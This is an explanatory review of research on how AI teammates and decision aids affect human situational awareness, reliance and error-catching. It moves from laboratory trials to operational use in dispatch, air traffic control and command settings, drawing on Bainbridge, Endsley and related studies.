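# How AI teammates affect human performance and situational awareness in trials and in operations

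## What an AI teammate, situational awareness and reliance mean

Emergency dispatchers, air traffic controllers, doctors and military staffs increasingly share their work with AI systems. Before adopting one, an organisation will often run a trial to compare how people perform a task with and without it. The benefit sometimes carries over into daily work, but it can also shrink or disappear, and occasionally people do worse than they did before they had the system. Why might a system that improved results in a trial fail to do so in daily work?

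The software may well be the same in trials and in operations, but the people can differ, as can the cases that reach them, the pressure they work under, and how much they know about what is happening when the software makes a mistake. Researchers have terms for most of this, though they do not all use them the same way.

### The AI teammate

An AI teammate is an AI system that does part of a task it shares with people, however clever or human-like it is. In an emergency call centre, for example, software can analyse the sound of a call and show the dispatcher an alert when the words resemble those in earlier cardiac arrest calls. The dispatcher then decides what help to send. In air traffic control, a conflict detector projects the flight paths of the aircraft in a sector and warns the controller of any pair that will come too close. In a command post, a battle-planning aid uses the objective,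 the terrain and the positions of the forces to draft several courses of action, which the staff compare, amend or reject. The AI's part of the task can be as narrow as the dispatch alert, or it can include much of what people used to do by themselves, as with the planning aid.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers to call AI systems "supertools" rather than "teammates". According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of ideas about human-AI collaboration, he objects that talk of teammates blurs who is responsible and encourages designers to imitate human company. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine replied to him in *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of its report on human-AI teaming. The committee acknowledged that current systems fell well short of a good teammate, but it kept the word because it defines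 a team by its members' dependence on one another. By that definition, a soldier does not form a team with a helmet, but a search-and-rescue crew does form one with its dogs, even though the dogs do not have equal authority.

Researchers apply the label to very different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers on "human-AI teams" and found five main types of team, along with several studies that fitted none. Most papers (34) paired one person with one AI, and the person's job was often just to accept or reject a recommendation. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer from one type to another. The label is also not a reliable sign of usefulness. In *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of students working with AI agents, the students used more teammate vocabulary about the agent they rated less helpful, although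 word counts are only a rough guide to what people think.

### What the controller knows

Situational awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. These three levels come from a definition the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) builds on it.

For an air traffic controller with a dozen aircraft on her screen, perception is seeing that one flight is level at 34,000 feet, heading north, and that another is descending through 37,000 feet from the west. Comprehension is realising that the second flight has permission to descend through the first one's altitude, close to where their tracks cross. Projection is working out that the two will be too close in about three minutes, and that she still has time to stop the descent at 35,000 feet. She can fail at one level without failing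 at the one below it, for example by seeing both aircraft but forgetting which clearance she gave.

A conflict detector is designed to make the projection for her. If its warning is wrong or never comes, she needs the other two levels to notice. The next section covers the theory of what determines whether she still has them. She also needs to be aware of the detector itself: whether it is running, how good its data are, and whether it has accounted for the instruction she gave ten seconds ago.

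Controllers seldom work alone. Team situational awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness their own job requires. If the controller talking to an aircraft needs to know about a change of route, it is not enough that the colleague arranging handovers with neighbouring sectors knows. Shared situational awareness is narrower and concerns only what both of them need to know. The National Academies committee expected many mismatches when one member is an AI system, because people and machines take in different data and interpret them differently. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds roles to Endsley's team model, including fixed roles and roles that change during the work. When a task passes from the machine to the person, the person then needs the information required to do it.

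Endsley found 47 studies in which situational awareness predicted performance. However, *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, repeats a warning that selecting results by their statistical significance can make awareness look more predictive than it is. A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), pooled 87 studies and found a moderate positive association with task performance, which seems a sensible estimate. Awareness and performance are worth measuring separately, because a controller can understand the situation well and still choose badly, or understand it poorly and get lucky.

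### Freezing the simulation

The best-known direct measure is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers first establish what a person in the role has to know and turn it into questions with clear right and wrong answers. The controller then works a simulated shift. At a random moment, the experimenter pauses the simulation, blanks the display and asks her questions at each level. Which aircraft are in your sector, and at what altitude? Which of them is off its clearance? Which pair will come too close if nobody acts? She answers from memory, the experimenter checks her answers against the state of the simulation, and the simulation resumes. *Cognitive States Matter* applied this method of pausing and questioning to drivers.

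Several freezes give a score for each level, with and without the AI. Separate scores are more informative than a total because a conflict detector could raise the projection score while lowering the perception score.

According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, SAGAT detects differences between experimental conditions better when the questions come at random times than when they all come at the end. An alternative is to question people while they continue working. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found that SAGAT was more sensitive than these real-time questions and predicted performance better. However, all the support for SAGAT's validity came from a couple of earlier reviews, and it is unclear how independent that evidence is.

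A much simpler method is to ask people how well they understood the situation. But a controller who never noticed an aircraft has no reason to lower her rating for missing it. Her rating will reflect how confident she felt, and a tool that runs smoothly can make people feel confident whether or not they know what is going on. In *Situation awareness measurement*, Salmon et al. reviewed SAGAT, the self-rating scale SART and other techniques for use in military command and control, and concluded that no valid and reliable technique for that setting had yet emerged.

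SAGAT is the best-supported measure of awareness, but it works only in simulated work because nobody can freeze real air traffic. For this reason, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested brain measurements as a substitute in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, a study that Endsley co-wrote. The same limit makes using SAGAT in operational testing a problem for trial design. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) proposes common definitions for such testing.

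### Following the machine, and checking it

Reliance is what people do with the AI's output. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means ignoring it when it is right. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the human notices and corrects.

Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Suppose the dispatch alert fires on 100 calls and is right about 80 of them. The dispatcher follows 76 of the 80 correct alerts, and she catches 8 of the 20 false ones. She ends up with 84 right decisions. If she would have got 78 right unaided, the trial shows a gain of six. In general, if *p* is the share of alerts that are right, *f* the share of right alerts that she follows, and *c* her catch rate, the share of right decisions is

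*pf* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

In a city with worse phone lines, where only 60 alerts in 100 are right, she would get 57 + 16 = 73 decisions right with the same habits. If she would still have got 78 right on her own, she now makes five fewer correct decisions with the tool than without it. She still catches 40% of the wrong alerts, as she did in the trial, but that rate hardly mattered there because so few alerts were wrong.

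This sum leaves out every call that produced no alert. Those calls matter because of automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for evidence. Automation bias can lead a dispatcher to act on a wrong alert, which is an error of commission. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a caller describes a cardiac arrest, no alert appears, and the dispatcher misses it too. A trial that examines only how people respond to alerts will miss all errors of omission.

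Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. Someone who rarely checks a system that almost never fails is using her time well, and would be complacent only if the system failed more often. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, argue that a long run of good performance makes operators more likely to trust a system, even to the point of setting aside their own experienced judgement. They also describe the out-of-the-loop operator, who is slow to spot a failure or cannot respond to it properly after a spell of monitoring instead of acting. When the automation fails to do a task, the human has to take it over, which is called return to manual.

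How hard that is depends partly on the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does. The work is usually divided into four stages: sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. The conflict detector handles much of the first two and leaves the controller to decide and act. A version that proposed a new heading would move into deciding, and one that transmitted the heading to the aircraft would be acting. An older scale, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, runs from level 1, where the human does the whole job before handing it to the computer to implement, to level 10, where the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. Tsamados and colleagues point out that nobody has given proper guidance on applying that scale to particular contexts. An advantage of the four stages is that they can describe a machine that does nearly all of the sensing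 and none of the acting.

### From the laboratory to routine use

A trial is any planned test of the human and the AI together, and an operational setting is real work with real consequences, done by the people who normally do it. There are several levels of realism between a student at a keyboard and a controller on a normal shift, and researchers lose some control with each increase in realism.

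In the laboratory, volunteers do a simplified task on a computer. The researcher can assign people to conditions at random, repeat the task hundreds of times and include seeded failures, which are AI errors introduced on purpose to see how people respond. The laboratory is therefore the best place to establish cause and effect. However, the volunteers are often not experts, and their mistakes have no harmful consequences.

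Simulator studies use trained operators and equipment close to what they use at work. Researchers can still seed failures, including ones that would kill people in real operations, and can still use SAGAT. But qualified controllers are hard to recruit, so samples are small, and participants expect something to go wrong much more than they would on a real shift.

In demonstrations and exercises, working units use the system with their own radios and chains of command, in real weather. This reveals problems of fit that don't appear in any simulator. But the organisers usually get few repetitions and no clean comparison group, and when the developer's engineers are standing by to help, some of the performance is due to them.

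A live trial uses real patients, calls or aircraft and, if properly randomised, gives the most direct estimate of benefit. However, the organisers can hardly plant dangerous errors in it, so rare failures may never appear during the trial. The staff may also have had extra training and know they are being studied. Routine use, without that training and observation, is what people most want to know about. It is also the hardest to learn from, because often there is no comparison group and nobody finds out which of the AI's outputs were wrong.

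A study's length matters as well as its realism. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) observes that real teams last for more than one interaction and have a history from before the AI arrived, which a one-off session in an artificial environment cannot reproduce. In *Out of sync*, teams with an agent built for support at first rated their collaboration lower than teams with an agent built for cognitive help, but rated it higher by the end of the five weeks. Most studies would have stopped after the first session and drawn the opposite conclusion. However, these were students' ratings, not measures of how well they did, and the analysis left out one of the five sessions because of a technical error.

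### What 104 studies cover

The research is mostly done in controlled settings. Hughes and Habli sorted their 54 studies (one paper contained two) by environment. Of these, 29 used an experiment or simulation, 17 used a commercial game, 6 used a purpose-built game or platform, and 2 used an educational setting such as coursework. No category covers hospitals, control rooms or command posts during normal operations.

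*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review. It covers 104 peer-reviewed studies that tested human-AI teaming on people, selected from 1,084 records found by searching five databases for work published in English from January 2015 to August 2025. Of the 104 studies, 22% were not tied to a particular industry and 19% involved games. Aviation and the military together made up 12%, emergency response 11%, healthcare 9% and engineering design 8%, with smaller shares for fields such as supply chains, education and driving. Performance was the main subject of 24 studies and trust of 15. Only one study is listed as examining situational awareness by name, though others may have measured it under a heading such as team cognition.

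Kargarnovin and colleagues see a shift since 2020 from controlled demonstrations towards applied, high-stakes work, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. They infer the shift from a map of keywords and their average publication dates, and they assigned each study to a domain by its task setting or its *intended* use. A triage exercise on a screen therefore counts as healthcare, and several of the high-stakes studies they discuss are simulations, including one of intensive care and one of driving. They also did not grade the quality of the studies, although they give quality assessment as a reason for choosing a systematic review.

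The review calls for longitudinal studies and studies in context as priorities for the field. It does not count existing studies of either kind, so it supports only a general impression that they are scarce. Some of this apparent scarcity may come from the search terms. The review searched for "human-AI teaming" and "human-AI collaboration", and a hospital reporting what happened after it switched on an alert has no particular reason to use either phrase.

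## Theory: why a good trial can be followed by poor performance in use

Few studies follow an AI system into daily work, so anyone judging a trial has to rely partly on theory about what will change afterwards. Much of that theory is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating an industrial plant can enlarge the problems with human operators that the designers hoped to remove. The designers think the operator is unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

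Her paper reports no experiment of her own, so it is best read as a set of predictions. Most of them are about how well people catch a machine's mistakes, and some arithmetic shows when how well they do so matters.

### Team error

Suppose an AI system gives advice on every case and is wrong in a share *e* of them. People catch a share *c* of those errors. They also spoil some advice that was right, at a rate *h*. The share of cases that end wrong is then

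team error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*.

The first term is the AI's errors that people accept, and the second is the good advice they overrule. The calculation is the same as for the dispatch alerts, except that it counts wrong decisions instead of right ones.

All the figures in this example are invented, and *h* is 0 to begin with. In the trial, the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the staff catch 80% of its errors, so 0.4% of cases end wrong. Without the AI, the staff would have got 3% wrong. A year later, they catch only 20% of its errors, so 1.6% of cases end wrong. That is four times the trial figure but still much better than 3%, so withdrawing the tool because of the increase would be a mistake. The organisation then starts using the tool on harder cases, where the AI is wrong 10% of the time. The staff still catch 20% of its errors, so 8% of these cases end wrong. The tool now does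 harm, because the staff would have got 7% wrong without it.

If *u* is the unaided error rate, the tool does harm when *e*(1 − *c*) > *u*, that is, when *c* < 1 − *u*/*e*. On the harder cases, the staff therefore need to catch at least 30% of the AI's errors to break even. On the original cases, they would make fewer errors with the AI even if they approved everything unread, because its error rate is 2% and theirs is 3%. As long as people don't wrongly override correct advice, a falling catch rate can cause harm only on cases where the AI alone does worse than the people alone. On other cases, it can only shrink the benefit.

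People do overrule correct advice, though, and even a small *h* matters because it applies to nearly every case. If the staff in the trial had overruled 1% of the correct advice, team error would have been about 1.4% instead of 0.4%. Telling people to be more sceptical of an accurate system can therefore easily increase team error.

### Why people catch fewer errors

In a trial, a dispatcher may only have to take calls and respond to alerts. On a normal shift, she also has to listen to a radio, answer a colleague's question and finish a form. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the empirical studies and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. The dispatcher will catch fewer of the AI's errors even when she is right to focus on the manual tasks.

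Someone who watches a process also knows less about it than someone who runs it. Bainbridge observed that a person running a plant by hand keeps in mind the results of her earlier predictions and decisions rather than raw readings, and that this knowledge takes time to build up. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. Similarly, an air traffic controller who cleared a flight to descend will probably remember that it is descending, but if software issued the clearance, she has to find that out.

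Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively watch a display where very little happens. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm helps, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken.

Even close attention does not let people check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer was installed because it makes those decisions better than they do. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called such monitoring an impossible task. The staff officers reviewing an AI's battle plan are in much the same position if the system weighed more options than they could work through themselves.

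Skills fade more slowly, often over a longer period than a trial lasts. An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that experts who have only monitored a plant for a long time may control it like novices, and that they will have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. She also worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Researchers have since reported a similar decline in skill among doctors performing colonoscopies without AI after getting used to having it.

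Skill loss also distorts comparisons of performance with and without the AI. If people have become worse at working unaided since they started using the AI, switching it off for a week will make it look more valuable than it is. A fair comparison would set their performance with the AI against how well they would be doing if they had never had it.

Stress and time pressure reduce checking because checking takes time. A dispatcher who needs 20 seconds to verify an alert can manage it when calls come every three minutes, but not when a flood has filled the queue with calls. Vigilance also declines with fatigue and mental load (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*). An organisation can't solve this just by insisting on full checking. Bainbridge described a study in which people performed worse with a computer aid because they still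 made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

Finally, errors are harder to spot when they are rare. After 400 correct answers in a row, few people will expect the next one to be wrong. Automation can also compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until it is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. AI systems often don't fail obviously, and Gonzalez and colleagues warn that in unfamiliar conditions they may fail silently and with high confidence.

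### When the cases change

The AI's error rate can also rise after the trial. A machine-learning system learns statistical patterns from its training data, and it may do worse when the data change and no longer fit those patterns, which engineers call distribution shift. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) argues that real operations are usually less structured and predictable than laboratory studies. Military and emergency teams may have poor maps or none, and they may lose satellite communications. An adversary may also be deliberately creating confusion.

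When *e* rises, *c* can easily fall. A bad phone line makes a call harder for the software to classify and makes it harder for the dispatcher to hear that the software is wrong. She is then least able to catch errors on the calls where they are most common, so the average catch rate from a trial with mostly clear calls poorly predicts the catch rate on a night of unclear ones.

### What a trial can miss, in either direction

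Suppose an AI errs once in every 500 cases on average, and its errors are independent of one another. Its chance of getting through a 200-case demonstration without a mistake is

(1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If an AI system makes an error in one of every 500 cases, about two thirds of 200-case demonstrations will be flawless. The organisers would need roughly 1,500 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. A perfect run of 200 cases is also compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an error rate as high as 1.5%. In a service that handles 100,000 cases a year, that rate would produce 1,500 errors, compared with 200 at a rate of one in 500.

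Seeing one error also isn't enough to estimate what share of errors people will catch. A trial of 5,000 cases would produce about ten errors. If the staff caught eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 44% to 97%. A fairly large trial can measure the AI's accuracy precisely and still leave the catch rate almost unknown. Seeded failures provide more errors to count, but they also make errors common, and people look harder for errors when they are common.

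Assuming independence can overstate how likely a demonstration is to reveal a problem. If the AI fails on every caller with a certain accent and the organisers happen to include no such callers, the demonstration will not reveal the problem, however long it runs.

A tool can look even better in a trial when researchers are watching, the volunteers are keen and engineers are there to help. If the developer also picks the test cases, these will tend to be ones the tool handles well.

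Trials can also understate how well a tool will work in use. Novices who have had an hour's practice haven't learned where the AI is strong, so they may overrule good advice that they would accept a month later. People also adapt the equipment. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) recalls a study of anaesthetic teams given new technology for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and arranged the display so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The staff began calling this the "normal" screen, although somebody had to set it up again every time. The equipment might have failed a trial in its first week, before anyone had worked out this set-up. If an engineer had done the set-up, the equipment might have passed without anyone recording how much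 work it needed.

Trials also leave out colleagues. Standard models of people working with automation usually assume one person and one machine. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* cites field studies in which team members stayed aware of one another's work and stepped into one another's roles when necessary. In a real control room, a colleague may catch an error that the operator misses.

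It is therefore not safe to assume that every trial is too optimistic. For a developer's own demonstration, it is a reasonable guess.

### Endsley's ironies of AI

Bainbridge wrote about automation that followed rules its designers had specified. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argued that all the problems Bainbridge identified still apply when the machine learns its behaviour from data, and added five more.

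The first irony is that AI is still not very intelligent, so people have to stay involved. Endsley's argument depends only on the weaker claim that AI can fail in situations unlike its training, which Gonzalez and colleagues were still making in 2026. Her examples are outdated, because AI systems have become far more capable since she described ChatGPT as able only to rephrase the information in its database and predict the next words.

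According to the second irony, people understand an AI less well as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. Such an AI has no rules that users can read, so they have to learn from experience what it can do, and an update can make that experience misleading. An update can also make a trial's results misleading, because staff may use a version that nobody tested with people. Endsley wants developers to test each changed version with human users before deploying it.

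The third is that capable AI makes people less able to compensate for its shortcomings. People who realise that they understand a situation poorly tend to act cautiously and look for more information, but people are bad at realising this. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found that objective and subjective measures of situational awareness correlate very poorly. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported increased complacency. Both could be true, since a driver may look around more at some times and stop paying attention at others.

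The fourth irony concerns the AI's hidden limitations and biases. People often start from its recommendation and then look for evidence for or against it, so their judgement isn't independent of the AI's. The fifth is that natural language makes the AI's reliability harder to judge. A fluent answer may not show how old the data are, where they came from or whether the sources disagreed.

An AI's changing behaviour, hidden limits and fluent answers all leave people without the information they need to tell a wrong output from a right one. Better design could provide some of that information. Endsley cites two meta-analyses in which making systems more transparent improved situational awareness and reduced out-of-the-loop problems. People miss errors partly because of the display, so it would be a mistake to rely only on telling them to concentrate.

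### Do "complacency" and "situational awareness" explain anything?

Some researchers think that these concepts only rename the failures they are supposed to explain. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example. They argued that researchers who use such a concept replace one label with another without breaking it down into things they can measure, that no observation could prove the concept wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for.

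*The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) argues that "loss of situation awareness" means only that the investigator now knows more than the operator apparently did then. Dekker illustrates the problem with a circular explanation borrowed from the psychologist John Flach, in which an operator lost situational awareness because he was complacent, and we know he was complacent because he lost situational awareness. Dekker thinks the phrase is harmful, and describes a criminal case in which the prosecution claimed that an operator had lost situational awareness and was therefore negligent.

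Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens cited a large body of experiments to defend situational awareness, mental workload and trust against the charge of being unfalsifiable folk concepts. Researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and can supplement the measurements with computer models. They also maintained that the concepts are distinct from performance. If so, someone can be well aware of a situation and still fail, and a failure doesn't prove that awareness was missing.

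Loss of situational awareness seems a defensible explanation in experiments, because researchers can measure awareness before anyone knows the outcome. When they freeze a simulation and question the controller, her score may turn out not to predict how the scenario ends. The explanation is not defensible in an accident report whose only evidence that the crew lost awareness is the crash. Complacency is harder to defend. Before calling someone complacent, a researcher should establish how often she ought to have checked, which depends on how often the system fails and how much time and attention a check takes. Without that standard, the word means little more than that she missed something.

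*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* partly answers the criticism that complacency is only a label for the effect, because it proposes a mechanism that produces it. The paper presents a computer model, based on neural network principles, of how a person performs with automation. The model reproduces the decline in monitoring, the effects of task complexity and variable reliability, and the effect of handing control back to the person from time to time. However, it is easier to match known findings like these than to predict new ones.

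Another reply, *Broken components versus broken systems*, argues that systems, not people, lose situational awareness. This view would make it harder to blame an individual. It also suits teams with AI members, because the crucial fact may be in the software, where nobody thinks to look.

Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. The catch rate is one such characteristic, and the team-error formula contains no mental states, so its results don't depend on who is right about the concepts. The formula can't predict when people will stop catching errors, though, and research on attention still seems the best guide to that. More recently, Hollnagel and Dekker have argued that human variability is an asset because it fills the gaps between how designers imagine the work and how people do it. In the formula,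 variability can help or hurt, because the same willingness to depart from the AI's advice that lets people catch its errors also leads them to replace some of its correct answers with wrong ones.

### Does a more accurate AI narrow the gap?

Endsley's "automation conundrum" holds that the more automation is added and the more reliable it becomes, the less likely the operators overseeing it are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Wickens described a related pattern, the "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves routine performance but can make the outcome more catastrophic in unusual situations.

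Staff can cancel out an improvement in the AI by checking it less carefully, but only up to a point. In the invented example, suppose the developer reduces the AI's error rate from 2% to 0.5%, and the staff relax, so that they catch 20% of its errors instead of 80%. Team error stays at 0.4%. But if the AI's error rate were below 0.4%, the new team would make fewer errors than the old one even if nobody checked anything. A more reliable AI would also narrow the gap between trial and use. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 20% after the trial, team error rises by 1.2 percentage points with the old AI and by only 0.3 with the new one.

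This assumes that the AI is also more accurate in the cases it handles in use. Suppose instead that it improved only on cases like those in the trial, and is still wrong in 10% of the harder ones. If its record on the easy cases leads staff to trust it so much that they catch only 5% of its errors, 9.5% of the hard cases end in error, compared with 8% with the less accurate AI and 7% without any AI.

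The formula also counts every error equally. A lower error rate is a weak reason to use a conflict detector that prevents a hundred minor losses of separation but leaves the controller unable to stop one collision.

A more accurate AI should therefore narrow the gap when the cases in use resemble those in the trial, and may widen it when they don't. When *h* is 0, greater accuracy reduces the team's mistakes as long as the AI's error rate falls by a larger factor than the share of errors people miss rises. If people go from catching 80% of the AI's errors to catching 20%, the share they miss quadruples, so the AI's error rate has to fall to less than a quarter of what it was before the team makes fewer mistakes.

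## Laboratory experiments: what people do when the AI is wrong

Laboratory researchers decide when a machine fails, so they can measure how its past reliability affects the share of failures people catch. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a flight simulation run on a personal computer. They found that people caught fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

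### A machine that fails at a steady rate

Each person did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, moved fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four gauges, though software did most of the monitoring. When a pointer drifted off centre, the software normally detected this, turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it failed to detect the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to press the right key.

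*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to be an earlier account of the first of the two experiments. Twenty-four adults worked for two hours in ten-minute blocks, with 16 gauge faults in each block. For half the people in the constant condition, the software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block, and for the other half it caught 9. In the variable condition, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

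The two conditions did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block people in the variable condition caught significantly more of the faults that the software missed. After the fourth block they caught over 80%, while the rate in the constant condition stayed low. People in the variable condition did just as well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so their better monitoring did not come from neglecting their other work.

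More surprisingly, it made no significant difference within the constant condition whether the software missed two faults per block or seven. One might have expected people to watch the gauges closely when the software was missing nearly half the faults. However, each subgroup was small, so only a large difference would have shown up.

Parasuraman and his colleagues had predicted that software that behaved consistently would cause harm. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and that the view hardens if the device behaves the same way next time. People have less chance to settle on a view of software that keeps changing. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not measure anyone's view of the software, and people may instead have simply noticed when it suddenly got worse.

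People in the constant condition seem to have been complacent, in the sense of checking less often than the error rate warranted. The instructions may have given them a good reason to neglect the gauges, since the experimenters told everyone to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because software was handling the gauges, although they also asked people to supervise it. But people in the variable condition had the same instructions and caught more faults without visibly doing worse on their other tasks, so people in the constant condition could apparently have checked more.

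Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, and that constant reliability did no harm. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's later conclusion that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete for attention.

Another experiment in the 1992 report was more reassuring. Twenty-four other young adults did the tasks by hand for ten minutes. In three of the four groups, software then did one of the tasks for ten minutes before people took it back. People did better at some of the other tasks with this help, although the benefit faded with practice. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance when people took the task back. Ten minutes away from a task seems harmless, but they left open whether longer periods would be.

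### The more the machine does

Much of the evidence for the lumberjack effect, the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failures, comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the reviewers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by result, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the measure rose consistently as automation increased, −1 means it fell consistently, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

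| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The improvement in routine performance is the clearest result. With more automation, workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four, and the average effect was only borderline significant. Situational awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

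The awareness figure combines direct tests such as SAGAT with errors that the reviewers took as signs of poor awareness, such as following wrong advice. Inferring poor awareness from errors is close to the circular reasoning that Dekker objected to. The figure is therefore weaker evidence that loss of awareness causes people to perform badly after failures than it would be if every experiment had tested awareness directly.

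The reviewers found a sharper trade-off in six experiments that compared software that interprets information with software that also recommends or chooses an action. The added automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure, but only two of the six experiments appear to have contributed to the −0.90. The usual advice to keep people involved in choosing what to do seems sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than that correlation suggests.

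One of the 18 experiments, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, shows how mixed individual results can be. In line with the lumberjack pattern, people benefited most when the machine carried out actions for them, but only while it worked. When it failed, they recovered worse because they had been removed from that part of the task. Yet when the machine took over choosing between options, people had lower workload and higher situational awareness. Results were significantly worse when the person and machine generated options together than when either did so alone.

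Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. Simulator studies can test whether the pattern holds among professionals.

### Taking over in simulated air traffic control

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) compared two degrees of automation in the same task with 204 students at the University of Western Australia. Each student managed a simulated airspace sector that usually held about eight aircraft, accepting them as they arrived, handing them off as they left, and preventing conflicts in between. A conflict was a pair of aircraft that would come within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The three 30-minute scenarios together included 30 conflicts and 18 near misses, in which a pair came close but would have passed safely.

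Half the students had the lower degree of automation. It highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including near misses, and the student had to decide whether each pair would conflict. The other half had the higher degree, which resolved conflicts automatically by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Both versions failed on the same six conflicts, two per scenario, which the lower degree did not highlight and the higher degree did not resolve. The students had already practised detecting conflicts manually and knew they had to step in when the automation failed.

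Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer than the other students to resolve conflicts that the automation missed. At 510 knots, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation. The two groups resolved a similar number of these conflicts, with no significant difference in accuracy, so a trial that measured only accuracy would not have detected the delay.

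The lower degree of automation also had a drawback, because students using it intervened more often in pairs that were not going to conflict. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situational awareness. They also did not measure how well students detected conflicts when the automation was working, so we can't tell from this experiment which design was better overall. Students trusted the higher degree of automation much more, although both versions failed on the same conflicts. They also tended to report less workload and less engagement with it, but neither difference was clear enough to rely on.

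Griffiths and colleagues paused the simulation every three minutes and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10, to test whether these ratings predicted how the students would handle the next failure. For each point a student's workload rose above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed. For each point of fatigue above their own average, they were 1.40 times less likely. Students who were generally more tired than others also resolved fewer missed conflicts. These figures come from logistic regression, so they are presumably odds ratios. If so, a student who normally resolved 80% of missed conflicts would resolve about 70% after a one-point rise in workload.

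By contrast, for each point that a student's trust rose above their own average, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict. In an earlier study, the same team had found that rising trust made people slower to take over, by almost ten seconds per point among those who already trusted the automation highly. The new experiment included the same higher-degree condition, again with 102 students, but did not reproduce that result or a finding that some people responded faster as they grew more tired. The effect of workload was new.

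Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may rise because people are learning to predict when the automation will fail, which would help them catch the failures. Alternatively, students who were coping well may have felt more generous towards the automation, which would make trust a sign of good performance and not a cause of it. Either way, this evidence does not support treating high trust as a warning sign. High workload looks like a better warning sign, although it predicted failures in only one of the two studies.

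### Better than the person, worse than the AI

Most trials compare people who have an AI with people who don't. A stricter test is whether the combination beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied this test in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

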